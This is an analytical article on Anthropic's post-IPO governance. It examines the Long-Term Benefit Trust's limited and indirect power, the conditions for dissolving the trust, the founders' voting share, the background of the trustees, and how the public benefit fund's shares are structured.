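The trustees' power is indirect. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose the directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives decide when to release a model. The directors needn't be financially disinterested themselves, and those who weren't founders were among those allowed to sell stock on the first day of trading.

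Vacancies can weaken the trust further. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats in early October 2026, but one of those seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with Dario Amodei normally able to break a tie.

The conditions for removing the trust have changed. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement, according to Fortune. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had objected that the details were secret and that shareholders might be able to overrule the trustees whenever they disagreed. When loops read the company's certificate of incorporation, it gave shareholders no way to do this without the trust's consent, so the power presumably lay in the unpublished trust agreement.

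The listing gave that power to insiders. NPR reported that dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts towards the shareholder majority, outside investors can't stop the founders from dissolving the trust, and the employees' Class E votes become the main check on the founders.

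If the company counts those votes one per employee, the large majority of staff who joined after 2024 would decide, but if it weights them by equity, the early hires would. Either group might still side with the trustees, since Anthropic's employees have donated mostly to supporters of regulation. If dissolution does require all seven founders, any one of them could prevent it.

The founders' special share has one advantage over the usual kind of founder control. It has no monetary value, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and keep the same say over it. At most founder-controlled companies, selling or donating shares means losing votes, which is a reason to stay heavily invested. Anthropic's founders can reduce their exposure without losing power. The share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days. (Amodei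 also votes the shares held by two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.)

Trustees with no money at stake aren't necessarily good judges of AI. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Fortune describes a paper that warns of "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that guardians of a company's mission achieve the opposite of what they intended. Ben & Jerry's had independent directors who could protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli settlements, and Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local owner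 who continued selling there.

Investors will learn most from a dispute that costs money. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) argues that they should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

### The public benefit fund

Anthropic's public benefit fund will start with 846.8 million Class N shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. That is more than 5 per cent of the shares now in issue, so the company evidently based its 5 per cent figure on a fuller count of about 17 billion. Amodei included the contribution in his list of commercially costly choices, which Mowshowitz published.

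The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so its money is not under independent control, unlike the trustees' votes. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund won't use its stock for lobbying or political donations, which limits one way it could influence regulation.

The board may add another 2 per cent of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline. If the company's value rose from a baseline of $100 to $150, the fund's stake would grow from $5 to $10.50, while everyone else's would grow from $95 to $139.50, or by 47 per cent instead of 50. The other shareholders would keep nearly all of the reward for growth, and an employee who cared about the fund's causes would have another reason to want the company to grow.
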